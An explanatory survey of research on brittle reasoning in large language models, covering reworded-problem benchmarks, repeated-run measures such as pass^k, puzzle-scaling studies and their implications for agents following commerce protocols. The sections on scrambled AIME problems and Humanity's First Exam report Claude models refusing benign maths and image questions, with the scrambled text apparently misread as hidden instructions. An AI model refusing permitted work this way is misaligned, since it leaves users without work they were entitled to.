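# Brittle reasoning in large language models and what it means for agents that must follow communication protocols

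## Background: reasoning tasks, brittleness, agents and protocols

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The best of these models now answer questions and write software at or above the level of skilled people. They also sometimes fail on problems that look easier than the ones they solve, and a failure can appear when someone changes a name in the problem or asks the same question again. Researchers call a model brittle when its success changes greatly or unpredictably after a change to the problem that should not matter, or after no change at all. Brittleness is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot, but it matters more in an agent, a program that observes, decides and acts for someone, because an agent's messages can commit its owner to a purchase or a delivery, and the people it deals with need to know what those messages mean.

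Much of the evidence on brittleness comes from models that newer ones have overtaken. Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on November 20, 2026. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Yet in the same month, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues found in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) that the five best models got 96% to 98% of easy questions right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated run and every close variant of a question.

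### What a model does, and what counts as reasoning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the pick as a weighted random choice, controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the same question should give the same answer.

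In practice, the same prompt may not always produce the same output. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an explanation from researchers at Thinking Machines Lab of how this affects users. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the server groups the additions. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores for the next token each time it is sent. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output then follows from that different token.

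In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes intermediate steps instead of answering at once, and each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) credit the method with making multi-step reasoning possible on simple arithmetic word problems. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write such steps before it answers. It generates the steps token by token, like any other text, so they can also contain errors.

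*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), defines reasoning broadly as drawing conclusions and making decisions from available knowledge. It separates informal reasoning, the intuitive judgment of everyday and social life, from formal reasoning, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules, as in logic, mathematics and code. Reasoning differs from recall. A model can recall the boiling point of water because many of its training documents state it, but to work out which of five parcels will arrive late, given a timetable and a rule about holidays, it has to derive the answer from the question. Recall and reasoning can be hard to tell apart when a famous puzzle is used as a test, because the training text may include the solution and the model could be repeating it. This is one reason experimenters change the names and numbers.

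Song and colleagues class code generation under formal reasoning. Some programs do require a lot of reasoning, but others repeat routines that thousands of people have already published. Unlike with most other output, developers can run code against tests and discard what fails, so a model that needs four attempts may still be useful.

### How a model becomes part of an agent

On its own, a language model only produces text. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness", ordinary code that writes the prompts, tracks the state of the task, runs outside tools and loops through reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done. The model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that the harness carries out.

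*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service test, divides the work between a model and the functions it calls. To return a customer's parcel, the agent calls a function with an order number, a list of items and a payment method. The function is a few lines of Python and behaves the same way every time, but the model chooses which function to call and what to put into it. The functions enforce some of the company's rules, for example by returning an error if the payment method isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules exist only in a written policy. In the airline version of the test, the baggage allowance depends on membership status and cabin class. The model has to work out the number of paid bags from the policy, and no function checks whether that number is right.

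### Forms of brittleness

The best-known form of brittleness is failure when a problem's wording changes. To test for it, an experimenter makes a perturbation (a small deliberate change to a problem's names, numbers, phrasing or layout) and compares the model's success before and after. Some problems are harder than others, and that should not count against a model's stability. *Brittlebench* (2026) therefore splits the variation in a model's scores into a part due to task difficulty and a part due to phrasing. The part due to phrasing persisted across tasks, model sizes and reasoning settings, and the perturbations changed how the models ranked against each other.

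Models can also fail when a problem gets longer. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes the same procedure as multiplying two three-digit numbers, only with more steps, yet models have often managed the short version and failed the long one. It is debatable whether this counts as brittleness, since people also make more mistakes on long calculations, and even a small chance of error at each step adds up. The term fits best when accuracy collapses much sooner than one would expect from results on short problems.

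Finally, the same model can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and incorrectly on another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency across runs separately from robustness to perturbations. This separation is useful because variation between runs can be mistaken for an effect of wording. Suppose a model solves a problem nine times in ten, and an experimenter rewords the problem, asks once and gets a wrong answer. The rewording may have had no effect, since one run in ten would have failed anyway. Averages over hundreds of problems will still reveal a real effect of wording, but identifying one on a single problem requires repeated runs of both versions.

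### Counting success over several tries

Three measures recur in this literature. Pass@1 is the chance that a single try succeeds, and most published scores use it. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. Researchers adopted it for tasks such as code generation, where tests can identify a correct attempt. Yao and colleagues added pass^k, the chance that all *k* tries succeed, because a customer-service agent has to handle the same request correctly every time.

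To estimate pass^k and pass@k, an experimenter runs a task *n* times and counts *c* successes. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), and the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). The experimenter then averages each estimate over all the tasks. With seven successes in eight runs, pass@1 is 87.5%. Any four of those runs include at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%. Only 35 of the 70 possible sets of four avoid the one failure, so pass^4 is 50%.

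Now take a model that always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 90% of the time on the other half. Its pass@1 is the average of 100% and 90%, or 95%. On the shakier half, four successes in a row have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, about 66%, so pass^4 over all tasks is the average of 100% and 66%, about 83%. It is tempting to think that pass@1 fixes the other figures. It does not, as a comparison with two other imaginary models makes clear:

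| How the model succeeds | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time on every task | 95% | over 99.99% | 81.5% | 35.8% |
| Always on half the tasks, 90% of the time on the rest | 95% | over 99.99% | 82.8% | 56.1% |
| Always on 95% of tasks, never on the rest | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

All three models fail equally often over a large and varied workload, but the remedies differ. The model in the bottom row fails on the same tasks every time, so retrying does not help. A developer can instead find those tasks through testing and send them to a person. With the other two models, retrying nearly always works, provided that something can recognize a wrong answer. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise interprets the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign of solutions that a model can produce but does not produce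 consistently. It adds that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after further training.

The timing of the check matters for an agent. A program can discard a bad draft of a message and ask the model for another, but once the message is sent, the recipient may already have acted on it.

### A buyer, a seller and a protocol

An interaction protocol is a set of rules stating which roles may send which messages, when, and with what information. *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) gives a small example for purchases. The buyer's agent requests a quotation, giving an identifying number and the item wanted. The seller's agent replies with a quote, which adds a price. The buyer's agent then sends either Buy or Reject, but not both, which ends the enactment (one run of the protocol). The seller's agent cannot quote before it knows the item, and it cannot answer a request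 for a ball with a quote for a hat under the same number. Christie and colleagues write these rules as an information protocol, which specifies the information each message requires and creates instead of fixing an order of messages.

Once the quote has arrived, Buy and Reject are both legal messages because the protocol allows either. The correct one depends on the buyer. In one of the sample programs, the buyer's agent accepts any price below 20 and rejects the rest. If the agent sends Buy when the quote is 25, it follows the protocol but spends more than the buyer wanted to. A correct message is a legal one that the agent's principal, the person or organization it acts for, would want it to send.

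Ordinary software can check whether a message is legal using only the protocol and a record of the messages so far. In the system that Christie and colleagues built, a protocol adapter sits between the network and the agent's decision code. It gives the decision code the messages it may send and checks the ones it returns, but does not judge whether a price of 25 is too high. If faulty decision code fills in both Buy and Reject for the same purchase, the adapter sends neither.

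The example is simple, but *Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) applies the same approach to checkouts under an existing protocol, the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led effort to standardize shopping by AI agents. The paper's agents worked with Google's sample agents. An adapter computes which actions are possible at each moment. The developer, or in principle a language model, picks one and fills in the values, and so makes "domain decisions, not protocol decisions".

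### Where the question comes from

The same three researchers had raised the matter a year earlier in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025). In one sentence of that paper, which is about software tools, they wrote that language models match people at tasks such as answering questions and generating code, "though with well-known limitations in reasoning". They tested no models, and for the limitations they cited only a 2024 paper by Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati on the "brittle foundations" of ReAct, a way of prompting agents.

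Chopra and colleagues take no position on how an agent makes its decisions, except where a decision becomes a communication. There the agent must follow the protocol, because agents built by different people cannot otherwise work together. It must also respect what its messages mean. For example, a buyer who accepts an offer takes on a commitment to pay the price, and an agent that ignores this can expose its owner to penalties. Chopra and colleagues also hoped for agents that could themselves reason about protocols. That leaves open how much of the rule-following the model should handle and how much should be left to the software around it.

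Gary Marcus had drawn a much stronger conclusion in his 2024 piece *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the idea that neural networks alone can reason, wrote that there is "just no way" to build reliable agents on a foundation where an irrelevant change of a word or two can alter the answer. He cited an Apple study in which changing the names in a problem shifted results by about 10%, a reasoning model whose performance declined as problems grew, and models that broke the rules of chess.

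The chess case is the most similar to the buyer and seller example. A model that moves a rook diagonally has sent an illegal message, and any ordinary chess program would refuse the move, however unreliable the player. Marcus's remedy, which combines neural networks with explicit manipulation of symbols, is close in spirit to this kind of check. His inference seems sound for an agent in which the model does everything, but too strong if an adapter blocks illegal messages. It still applies to messages that are legal but wrong, like the purchase at 25. How strongly it applies depends on how brittle models still are, and he was writing about models from 2024 or earlier.

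## Experiments that reword or slightly change a problem

Marcus drew his conclusion largely from perturbation experiments, which change a problem's surface details but keep its logic. A model that works from the logic should do about equally well on both versions. If it does worse on the new version, it may have been recalling the original, or the new version may be harder than the researcher believes.

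In one problem from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, so her total is 48 + 48/2 = 72. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) changes the numbers so that she sells to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May. The calculation has the same form, but the answer is now 30 + 30/5 = 36, so memorizing 72 doesn't help a model. Another variant could keep both original numbers and add that five of the clips were blue, a detail the solver must ignore because the answer is still 72.

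Changing the numbers in a problem prevents a model from relying on a memorized answer, but it can make the arithmetic harder. Adding an irrelevant remark doesn't change the arithmetic, but a reader may reasonably wonder why the remark is there. It is also easy to change the correct answer by accident. Barker and colleagues describe a variant in which Natalia sells "5 clips" in May instead of a fifth as many. The total would then be 35, and a grader expecting 36 would mark a correct answer wrong.

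### Early tests with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple made this design widely known with *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, filled in the blanks many times to produce different sets of questions, and compared each model's scores across the sets. Scores varied from set to set and were usually lower than on the original questions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. In a companion test, GSM-NoOp, they added a remark that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In its best-known item, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy on GSM-NoOp fell by up to 65%, and the Apple team concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training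 text.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, found even larger swings in accuracy with a simpler problem. Given how many brothers and sisters Alice has, the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself, and the number of brothers is irrelevant. They wrote four versions that differ only in the two numbers, both at most seven, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, got one version right in nearly all of its 60 runs and another in almost none.

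There were too many runs for chance to explain the gap. The models also did well on control questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has, so trouble with small numbers or family words cannot explain it either. One control asked for the total number of girls, which equals the answer to the original question. The models could do each part of the task but seem to have failed to consider the family from the brother's perspective.

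The question could be read as ambiguous, since Alice's brother might have half-sisters. All four versions allow that reading equally, so it cannot explain why a model passes one and fails another. Nezhurina and colleagues saw similar swings with a version about friends instead of siblings, which included a sentence to remove the ambiguity.

The early reasoning models in the paper, including o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored higher on average, but their scores still varied widely between versions of the problem. The paper also contains evidence that a problem like this loses its value as a test once it is public. After training on Alice problems, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, went from scoring zero to performing well across the versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on Alice problems from before and after its release also suggested that the older ones had leaked into its training text.

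### New numbers in 2026

Barker and colleagues used a program to change the numbers in problems. The program has a language model write the calculation for a problem as a formula, checks that the formula gives the known answer, picks new values, and computes the new answer from the formula. They started from problems that GPT-OSS, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), had already solved, and tested three open-weight models on the variants. MAWPS, the second collection in the table, contains shorter and more regular problems than GSM8K.

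| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, original | MAWPS, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 98.8% |

Barker and colleagues report drops on GSM8K of 26, 19 and 12 percentage points, measured from 100% because GPT-OSS had solved all of the originals. Gemma4 and DeepSeek-R1 had not necessarily solved them, so their real losses are almost certainly smaller. This selection presumably also explains why all three models did better on MAWPS with new numbers than on the full original set, since the variants left out the problems that GPT-OSS had missed.

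The 12-point loss for GPT-OSS is closer to a true measurement, although a model whose answers vary somewhat would also miss a few of the original problems if asked again. Faulty variants could also account for some of the loss, since no person checked all of them. The program had more difficulty with GSM8K's longer stories, and only 39% of the GSM8K problems yielded a variant that passed the automatic checks, against 94% for MAWPS. So the effect is probably real on wordy problems and very small on simple ones, at least in open-weight models. Barker and colleagues did not test the leading closed models.

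### Typing errors

People who write to an agent make typing mistakes. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced letters with their neighbors on the keyboard, swapped adjacent letters, or inserted fillers such as "um". With one word in ten affected, the letter errors lowered accuracy substantially, while fillers had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to misspelled words being split into unfamiliar tokens. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with neighboring-key errors and to 56.9% with swapped letters.

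Zhu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 100 problems from each of four collections. On GSM8K, swapped letters lowered its accuracy from 97% to 82% with reasoning switched off, and from 96% to 73% with reasoning set to high. Averaged over all four collections, keyboard slips lowered accuracy by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. They conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage. With so few problems, the gap between the two settings could be partly due to chance, so it is safer to conclude only that reasoning did not help.

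Some of this loss should not count as brittleness. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the problem, but the grader still uses the original answer. In the four small open-weight models, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when a swap changed a number, compared with 33% when it changed only words. The loss from changed numbers is largely unavoidable, since no reader could recover the original figure either, but the 33% is a real weakness because a person would usually understand a misspelled word.

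An experiment by Zhu and colleagues also supports this reading. Scores fell by 21 points when they put swaps into text that the answer depended on, but by only 2.5 points when they put them into an irrelevant sentence of equal length. Correcting the spelling beforehand did not reliably help. For one small model, a spell-checker recovered 13% to 30% of the loss from keyboard slips but increased the loss from swaps, where it sometimes chose a fluent but wrong word.

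### Scrambled text that a program can restore

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, changed the text much more drastically, but only in ways that a program can undo exactly. They took problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and rewrote them in 13 ways. Some changes are mild, such as inserting "not not" before an adjective or announcing that "most" now means "least". Others reverse the letters of every word, alternate the words of two different problems, or lay the text out in a zigzag over several rows. The prompt explains the rule for every change except the double negations.

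GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weight models lost up to 54% on average, and some solved no problems on certain layouts. GPT-5.4 lost more, 23 points, when letters were swapped in far easier problems. This is probably because a reversed word still contains everything needed to restore it and the model has been told how, whereas a typing error may have destroyed a number and comes without instructions.

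These scores combine two tasks, decoding the text and solving the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the AIME 2024 problems when the text ran left to right and right to left in alternate rows, but 65% when it ran down and up in alternate columns. The problems were the same, so the difference must come from decoding. Some failures also came from the 32,000-token limit, because Golikov and colleagues counted any answer that reached it as wrong. Nemotron-7B, an open-weight model, wrote an average of 27,000 tokens per problem on one layout and solved none. Golikov and colleagues describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they did not test people, and copying out a competition problem this way sounds slow and error-prone.

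Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, which would place it among the weakest models, but most of that loss came from refusals to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions. A refusal still fails the user, but it isn't evidence that the model couldn't do the mathematics.

They also kept the problems the same and changed only what came before them. Each model had to solve several unrelated problems in a row, and only its answer to the last one was scored. All the open-weight models did worse on the last problem as the number of earlier ones grew, while the leading closed models were less affected. A long-running agent is in a similar position, because its context fills up with work on earlier steps.

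### Errors planted in the reasoning

A model's earlier reasoning steps are part of its input, so a fault in one of them also changes the problem. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the opening of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. Half of the openings were correct and half contained a planted fault. In one problem, a boy with 14 buttons receives 42 more and then gives away half. The planted line gave the sum as 54 instead of 56, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. On another problem, where a line stated that 40 − 7 = 89, Google's Gemini 3 Flash noted the typo and continued with 33.

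Planted arithmetic errors did the most damage, mainly to small models. Mistral's 3-billion-parameter model lost 58 points, its 8-billion-parameter model lost 29, and its largest model lost 8. GPT-5.2 lost 7 points, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost none. Aravindan and Kejriwal also fitted a curve of robustness against size, but they had to guess the sizes of the closed models, so comparisons between models from the same company are more trustworthy.

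The other faults mattered less. Averaged over all 13 models, a change of units lowered scores by 8.6 points, a false claim attributed to the problem's author by 2.8, missing steps by 2.2 and irrelevant extra remarks by 0.4. The figure for units is probably too high. Many of the questions ask how long something takes without naming a unit, so a model that continues in seconds can give a defensible answer and still be marked wrong. Each test used only 100 problems, so a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

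It is also not obvious that GPT-4o-mini reasoned badly about the buttons. Half of 54 is 27, so it made a valid inference from a false line, but it did not check that line against the question. Someone asked to complete a given solution might also take the given lines as fixed. Failing to check is still a serious fault in an agent, since other agents can also send it false lines.

### Humanity's First Exam

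The most recent evidence comes from Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published on November 24, 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each consisting of a seed question and three close variants. Of these prompts, 316 include an image and 228 are text only. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Eighteen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered every prompt six times, without tools.

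The strict score, called family pass^4, estimates the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. It is the product of the four prompts' separate pass^4 scores. Suppose a model runs each prompt six times and makes one mistake. The prompt it missed has a pass^4 of 5/15, so the family scores 33%, even though the model was right in 23 of 24 runs. A second miss on the same prompt lowers the family's score to 1/15, or about 7%.

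The table gives results for eight of the models. The last column repeats the strict score with the model set to reason only briefly.

| Model | One try | Same prompt, 4 of 4 | Whole family, 16 of 16 | Whole family, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 80.9% |
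| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 8.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, partly because even rare errors add up over repeated answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, its 97.8% accuracy would give it 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. It scored 92.4% because it missed about 11 of the 544 prompts nearly every time and almost never missed the others. Asking again would therefore not fix most of its remaining failures. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model missed in all six runs, and the other half from prompts that it missed only sometimes.

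A language model classified 73% of the wrong answers as caused by visual mistakes, typically miscounted objects or a misjudged position or direction. A second model put the share at 72%. Among the nine best models, strict scores ranged from 83% to 97% on families without images and from 64% to 89% on families with them.

More reasoning helped mainly with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased its strict score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on vision tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%. One of the largest average gains, 28.5 points across all 18 models, was on prompts with strict instructions about what to leave out or how to format the answer. An agent has to follow similar instructions when it fills in a message. However, Gemini 4 Neon did as well at low effort as at high.

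Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a panel had failed it at least once in four tries, and they applied a similar filter to every variant. The scores therefore don't show how often a model fails on ordinary easy questions. However, they gave most of the test unchanged to newer models, and 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting the prompts.

The variants are also not always equivalent. In the family with the neon sign, one prompt asks for the color of the second letter of every word and another for the color of every vowel, and each has its own picture. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three. This suggests a difficulty specific to that prompt more than a general instability. In most families that a leading model failed, the failure was due to a single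 prompt of this kind.

People were not tested under the same rule. Four people tried each seed question once, without tools, and nobody tried the variants. They were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, but the researchers had raised that figure by removing any question that fewer than three of the four people solved. The best models did better than people on a single try. How people would do on 16 answers is unknown. Someone who was right 90.8% of the time and made errors at random would answer all four prompts correctly, with one try at each, only 68% of the time. Human errors are probably not that random, but a strict score of 92.4% may well be above what most people would manage.

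Refusals affected scores less here than on the scrambled AIME problems. Only Anthropic's models refused, and counting refusals as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 audited those marked wrong and judged about 3% of them possibly correct or defensible, too few to change the overall findings.

### From fragile scores to "no reasoning"

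The Apple team and Marcus both concluded from unstable scores that the models do not really reason. This assumes that anything that reasons would be stable, but people are not stable by this standard. On the full set of candidate questions for Humanity's First Exam, people were right only 76% of the time on the mathematical and rule-following ones. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three out of four people left one out or added one. The natural explanation is that they slipped, which does not show that they lack the ability.

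The claim is stronger for the Alice problem. A careless solver should make mistakes about equally often on all four versions, but GPT-4 failed one of them almost every time. Something about the numbers in that version caused the errors, so Nezhurina and colleagues have good reason to say that GPT-4 failed to recognize the structure the versions share. But this result is for one kind of problem and an old model.

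Contamination, meaning test problems that have leaked into the training text, makes these results harder to interpret. If a model has memorized a benchmark, its original score was too high, and the lower score on fresh variants is more accurate. But leaked problems can also make a model look more robust than it is. The 2024 and 2025 AIME problems and their answers are public, so a model that decodes a zigzag might recognize the problem and recall the solution. Golikov and colleagues cannot rule this out, because their changes leave the answer the same.

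Changing the numbers in a problem rules out recall of a memorized answer, because the model has to compute a new one. GPT-OSS solved 88% of the altered GSM8K problems and 99% of the altered MAWPS problems. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that the model only matches patterns from memory. It seems much more likely that the model has a procedure that usually works on new cases but sometimes fails, for reasons that are difficult to see from outside.

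A developer who sees an agent succeed on one wording of a request has learned rather little about whether it will succeed on another. In Humanity's First Exam, a model's failure on one prompt only weakly predicted its failure on other prompts in the same family, so passing a few of them doesn't guarantee that a model will pass the rest.

### What has shrunk and what remains

Leading models have quickly become much steadier on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues chose the questions using the failures of a panel of models that included GPT-5.5, so a fair comparison has to leave those models out. Among models outside the panel, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a strict score of 54.2%, GPT-6 Astra 83.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2.

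The weaknesses that made headlines in 2024 have shrunk the most. Irrelevant remarks in the reasoning now do almost no harm to large models, most of these models catch a planted arithmetic error, and the best can restore scrambled text when told how. The evidence on changed names and numbers is thinner, because the 2026 test of new numbers covered only open-weight models. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on mathematical and rule-following families, so it is unlikely that a new name or number still often leads it to a wrong answer. Marcus's premise that changing an irrelevant word or two can alter the answer still holds occasionally, but it no longer describes how the best models usually behave on text.

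Models still sometimes solve the familiar version of a puzzle and miss the detail that researchers changed. This error, or accepting a false premise, accounted for about 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. An agent could likewise miss the one unusual clause in a contract that otherwise looks standard.

Images are still a weak point, which matters much more for agents that work from screenshots than for agents that exchange text messages. Typing errors in numbers will remain a problem for any model, because the intended number is lost. If an owner types 84 instead of 48, the agent may send a valid order for 84 clips.

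The gains also depend on the model and how long it is allowed to reason. Small, fast models remain very unsteady. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had a strict score of 41.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had 25.6%. Even GPT-6.2 Astra dropped from 98.3% to 57.2% on the mathematical and rule-following families when set to low effort. Developers would be inclined to save money by using a small model or a low setting for an agent that handles thousands of routine messages.

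## Experiments that make a problem longer or harder

Some experiments raise a problem's difficulty in small steps to find the point where a model stops succeeding. This differs from rewording a problem, where the experimenter tries to keep the difficulty the same. Some decline is expected as problems get harder, so the important questions are how early it starts and what causes it.

Tower of Hanoi is the usual example. A stack of n disks, largest at the bottom, sits on one of three pegs. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The method is the same at every size. To move ten disks, the solver moves the top nine to the spare peg, then the largest to its destination, then the nine on top of it. A program can replay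 a model's list of moves and find the first illegal one.

### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) brought this design to wide attention. The Apple team used Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap sides on a one-row board with a single gap. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their talent agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The team compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, on 25 tries per puzzle size. The models had up to 64,000 tokens and no tools.

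On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning solved the Tower of Hanoi nearly every time with five disks but almost never with eight. As puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their token limit.

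Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method into the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a recipe should take less work than inventing one, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The result is easier to interpret for Hanoi than for Checker Jumping, because the Hanoi prompt contained the standard recipe, which determines every move. The Checker Jumping prompt only described a trial-and-error search that backs out of dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution.

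On eight-disk Hanoi, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first error on the ten-disk puzzle, but fewer than 50 on the twelve-disk one. This is brittleness in the strict sense, because the shortest solution for twelve disks begins with exactly the 1,023 moves that solve ten, and the two extra disks stay at the bottom of the stack throughout those moves.

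### Did the models run out of room?

Critics replied within weeks. Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the Hanoi test measured output length. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for at most 12 or 13 disks fits within a limit of 64,000 tokens. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) put the maximum at 13 disks in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* and treated it as the point where the models Apple tested had failed.

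However, the models had collapsed at eight or nine disks, well below the ceiling. Lawsen concedes this but argues that models cut long answers short when they don't have to. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This habit may explain some incomplete lists, but it cannot explain an illegal move at move 40. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks, which addresses the objection about length without changing the main result.

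In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. No single answer came near the length limit, yet the model still failed at around eight disks. Resuming in the middle makes the task slightly harder, because the solver has to work out which part of the recipe comes next, but lack of room was clearly not the main problem.

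When two copies of the model took turns, the results were worse, with trouble starting at four disks. In most of these runs, the pair went back and forth without reaching the goal, but a rule checker would not have caught the problem because every move was legal. Two trading agents could get stuck in the same way, exchanging legal messages without completing a sale.

### Impossible river crossings

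Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was more damaging. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had kept the boat at three seats while adding pairs, but a boat that size cannot get six or more pairs across, so the models had been given zero on puzzles with no solution. The team removed those cases and replied that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onward, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

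Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran River Crossing with solvable cases only. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled up to 100 pairs with a four-seat boat. It also had little trouble with a two-seat boat, with which the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs in a three-seat boat. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so 100 pairs need nearly 200 moves but hardly any thought. With three seats and five pairs, very few sequences of crossings work, and the solver has to search for one. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Apple's team had also noticed that the models managed about 100 correct moves in Hanoi but often only four in River Crossing, and suspected that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare in training text.

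### Letting the model write a program

Khan and colleagues also argued that the text-only format made the models look worse than they are. They use the term "agentic gap" for the difference between what a model can do in text and what it can do with tools. In text, OpenAI's o4-mini failed the puzzle with five pairs and three seats, and sometimes declared it logically impossible. With access to Python, both o4-mini and the older GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved it by writing a program that searched the possible crossings.

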